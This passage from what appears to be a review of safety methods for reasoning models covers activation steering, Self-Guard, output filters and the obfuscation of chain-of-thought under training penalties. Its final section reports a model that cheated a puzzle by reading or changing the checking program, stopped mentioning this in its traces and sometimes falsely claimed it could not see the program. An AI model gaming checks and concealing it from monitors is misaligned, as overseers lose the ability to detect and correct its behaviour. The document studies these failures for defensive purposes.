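Steering changes a model's internal activations as it runs, without changing its parameters. It suits open-weight models because developers can access their activations. Li and colleagues scored traces and answers on twenty safety principles, and used the same principles to decide when and how to steer.

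For each principle *k*, they averaged the model's activations over examples that the judges had scored as safe (*μ*ₖˢᵃᶠᵉ) and over those scored as unsafe (*μ*ₖᵘⁿˢᵃᶠᵉ). The steering direction runs from the unsafe average to the safe one and has length 1:

*v*ₖ = (*μ*ₖˢᵃᶠᵉ − *μ*ₖᵘⁿˢᵃᶠᵉ) / ‖*μ*ₖˢᵃᶠᵉ − *μ*ₖᵘⁿˢᵃᶠᵉ‖

For a new prompt with activation *h*, the method compares the distances to the two averages:

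*g*ₖ = ‖*h* − *μ*ₖˢᵃᶠᵉ‖ − ‖*h* − *μ*ₖᵘⁿˢᵃᶠᵉ‖

A positive *g*ₖ means the activation is closer to the unsafe average. The method adds up the directions of all principles whose *g*ₖ exceeds a chosen margin, *δ*, multiplies the sum by a strength, *α*, and adds the result to *h*. The best version did this once, in the model's last layer, after the model had read the prompt and before it wrote anything.

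The researchers tested the method on 2,000 new prompts from the same sources as the examples and 2,000 from other sources. The table shows the number of harmful outputs before and after steering.

| Model | Prompts | Traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Same sources | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Same sources | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Same sources | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
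| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Other sources | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Other sources | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Other sources | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

Every count fell, but the number of harmful traces sometimes fell much more than the number of harmful answers. On prompts from the same sources, MiMo had 161 harmful answers and 54 harmful traces after steering. At least 107 of those answers, or about two-thirds, must therefore have followed a trace that looked harmless, so someone who monitored only the traces would have missed them.

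The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three general tests. The smaller DeepSeek model lost more on one of them, and MiMo lost more accuracy overall.

Choosing directions for each prompt seems to matter. When Li and colleagues applied all twenty directions every time, the small DeepSeek model's rate of unsafe outputs fell by 5 percentage points instead of 45, and the larger model's fell by 25 instead of 40. These results support intervening only where there is a risk, but every reported rate is a multiple of 5%, so the test may have used as few as 20 prompts.

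### During reasoning: turning awareness into refusal

Some models comply with a request even when their reasoning identifies a risk. *Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Qwen3-14B or a similar model to promote an essential oil as a treatment for mental illness.

Because its instructions included a safety reminder, the model wrote in its trace that it must not spread misleading information. It then wrote the advertisement, including an invented testimonial.

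Self-Guard combines a reminder with steering:

1. The system tells the model, before and after the user's request, to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content.
2. In advance, the researchers measure how this reminder changes the model's activations, on average, over harmful prompts from STAR-1.
3. As the model works on a request, the system pushes its activations further in the same direction.

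The new activation is *h*′ + *λv*, where *h*′ is the activation with the reminder, *v* is the average change and *λ* sets the strength. The system does this for every request, without a detector. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The first four rows give the percentage of harmful answers, and the last gives an F1 score, which is higher when a model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones that look similar.

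| Test | No defence | Reminder only | Self-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 35.5 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| SORRY-Bench | 53.9 | 22.7 | 16.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 40.3 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Fortress | 52.2 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| XSTest (F1, higher is better) | 83.1 | 92.6 | 92.0 |

The reminder alone accounts for 82% to 93% of the reduction in harmful answers, and it requires no access to the model's activations. Steering adds a smaller but consistent reduction. With Self-Guard, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge fell from 72.7% to 72.2%, while the 4-billion-parameter version's fell by about 2.5 points.

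Neither the reminder nor the steering increased harmful responses in a model that rarely gave them. Both lowered Qwen3-4B's harmful response rate on AdvBench from 0.6% to zero. But Zheng and colleagues count a refusal as a success, and refusing an ordinary request, such as one to discuss a late parcel, would be a failure. To reduce toxicity, developers would need a steering direction that leads to a polite answer. They might find one by measuring the effect of adding a reminder about courtesy to ordinary requests.

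### After reasoning: filtering or hiding the text

A filter can remove bad content after the model has written it. Ahrend and colleagues compared four "gatekeepers" that look for personal data in a model's output:

- Rules that search for patterns, such as the "@" in an email address. They had no patterns for names, sex, job titles or company names.
- A simple classifier trained on 2,220 texts, half of which contained personal data.
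- GLiNER2, a model with 205 million parameters that finds names and other kinds of information.
- A language model, o4-mini, that judges whether the output leaks anything.

No single filter was best for every model and reasoning length, so the researchers recommend combining filters. They weighted leaks by severity, so a credit card number counted nine times as much as a name.

During development, the judge tended to repeat its instructions and write long replies, which risked leaking the data again, much as in the parcel case. A short prompt, a ban on repetition and a strict output format solved this. A toxicity filter should likewise return only a label or a score, and the system should never pass the filter's explanation to the customer.

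Filters are useful for a clean model because they can withhold an answer without rewriting it. Suppose 50 of 10,000 replies are toxic, and a filter catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would remove 45 toxic replies and leave five, but it would also replace about 100 clean replies with a standard message, so about 100 customers wouldn't get the help they asked for. The spoil rate would be zero as long as the standard message is clean.

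The same filter would be less useful on traces, because a model may quote abuse there only to avoid it in the answer. Blocking every answer whose trace contains "idiot" would reject many good replies. Removing the word before displaying the trace would be better, but the system can't do that if users watch the trace appear word by word.

Hiding the whole trace from users has no effect on carry-over, so the customer in the parcel case would still read the insult in the reply. Staff might still find it in the logs. Hiding the trace also makes problems harder for outsiders to detect, because they can no longer tell whether a toxic answer followed toxic reasoning.

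### Comparing the methods

Only the recovery rates for Self-ReSET show how often a bad trace and a bad answer occurred in the same output, so the table gives rates of harmful answers instead of carry-over rates. None of the methods has a published spoil rate. The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method and model | Harmful answers | Trace | Over-refusal | Accuracy |
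|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Context Injection with guard, Qwen3-Thinking | 98% → 67% (DRA) | No exposure if the system blocks the request | Not tested | Not tested |
| 50 safety examples, s1.1-7B | 80.2% → 4.9% | Excuses before 37% of safe answers | Not reported | No loss |
| Recomposition, Qwen3-32B | 39.8% → 6.1% | Not scored | Not tested | 85.8% → 84.9% |
| Self-ReSET, Qwen3-8B | 44.0% → 4.9% | More recovery from unsafe traces | 1.2% → 3.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
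| Steering by principle, DeepSeek 7B | 360 → 203 of 2,000 | 354 → 197 of 2,000 | Not reported | 97.7% of original |
| Self-Guard, Qwen3-8B | 35.5% → 5.0% | Not scored | F1 83.1 → 92.0 | 72.7% → 72.2% |
| Hiding the trace | No change | Hidden from users, may remain in logs | No change | No change |

The missing spoil rates matter, because a safety method can make a well-behaved model much worse. SafeChain, a dataset of safe reasoning, provides the clearest example. Three groups used it to train Qwen3-8B as a comparison for their own methods. These are some of the percentages of harmful answers before and after that training:

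| Test | Zheng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.7 → 27.5 | – | – |
| StrongReject | – | 4.8 → 15.4 | 13.6 → 17.0 |
| GCG attack | 5.4 → 23.3 | – | 29.0 → 39.0 |
| HarmBench | 35.5 → 53.3 | 36.7 → 33.4 | – |
| WildJailbreak | 40.3 → 34.4 | 44.0 → 33.2 | 38.8 → 36.8 |
| PAIR attack | 53.0 → 38.0 | – | 81.7 → 70.7 |

In the 18 results for this model, the rate rose in all five cases that began below 30% and fell in 11 of the 13 that began higher. The break-even argument implies this pattern for a defence with a substantial spoil rate. A likely cause is that SafeChain made the model more willing to comply in general. After the training, Qwen3-8B answered every harmless prompt in the over-refusal test that Zhang and colleagues used.

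SafeChain's example responses come from a source other than the model being trained, so it isn't self-supervision. ThinkSafe paired the same prompts with responses the model wrote itself, and this made Qwen3-8B safer even on StrongReject, where the model already did well. The comparison favours self-written examples, though ThinkSafe also told the model to refuse.

### Why punishing toxic traces is risky

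A developer could also penalise toxic words in traces during training, but the model may then learn to stop writing about a problem without fixing it. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* cites work in which OpenAI researchers used a monitor of the reasoning trace as a training signal. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", another name for the reasoning trace.) This training could lead the model to continue unwanted behaviour in ways the monitor couldn't detect, so the researchers advised against training traces to look good.

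Toxicity differs from most unwanted behaviour because the words themselves do some of the harm. A penalty that removes an insult from a trace therefore reduces trace-only exposure. But the model may still treat a customer as unreasonable and write a contemptuous reply. The penalty would then have turned carry-over into answer-only harm and removed a warning that a monitor might have caught.

Leaving the trace out of the penalty may not be enough. In experiments described in the same research note, researchers penalised only the final output of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would activate a detector, and it lost reward for using the word "detector" in its answer. In some runs, the word disappeared from the trace as well.

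In another experiment, the researchers made a puzzle that the model could pass only by cheating, either by reading the correct answer in the checking program or by changing the program to accept any answer. A judge penalised explanations that mentioned reading the program. The model came to mention this less often in both its explanations and its traces, but it kept reading the program. It sometimes claimed that it couldn't see the program in the same turn that it opened it. The model passed 82.6% of the time with the penalty, compared with 93.8% without it.

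The researchers suggest two causes. The same parameters produce the trace and the answer, so a behavior learned in one can spread to the other. The answer also depends on the trace, so traces that avoid a subject tend to lead to answers that avoid it, and training rewards both.

Using separate models for the trace and the answer would address the first cause. In the detector puzzle, this sometimes kept the word in the trace, but the results varied widely. In the other experiment, training took 30% longer with two models.

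For the second cause, the researchers proposed changing how rewards affect training. Let *r* be the reward for solving the task, *p* the penalty (a negative number), and *g*ₜ and *g*ₐ the changes that would make the trace and the answer more likely. Ordinary training changes the parameters in proportion to:

(*r* + *p*)(*g*ₜ + *g*ₐ)

The proposed version removes the penalty's effect on the trace:

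*r* *g*ₜ + (*r* + *p*)*g*ₐ

This would need to go together with separate models, because a shared set of parameters could still carry the habit across.

These were small experiments with one model and artificial tasks, and other researchers who commented on them expected the effect to be weaker in larger models that distinguish more clearly between reasoning and answering. The effect could still occur with methods that reward only safe answers, including Self-ReSET. If a developer trains a model to give polite replies, its traces might also contain fewer insults, but that alone wouldn't show that its reasoning had become less hostile.
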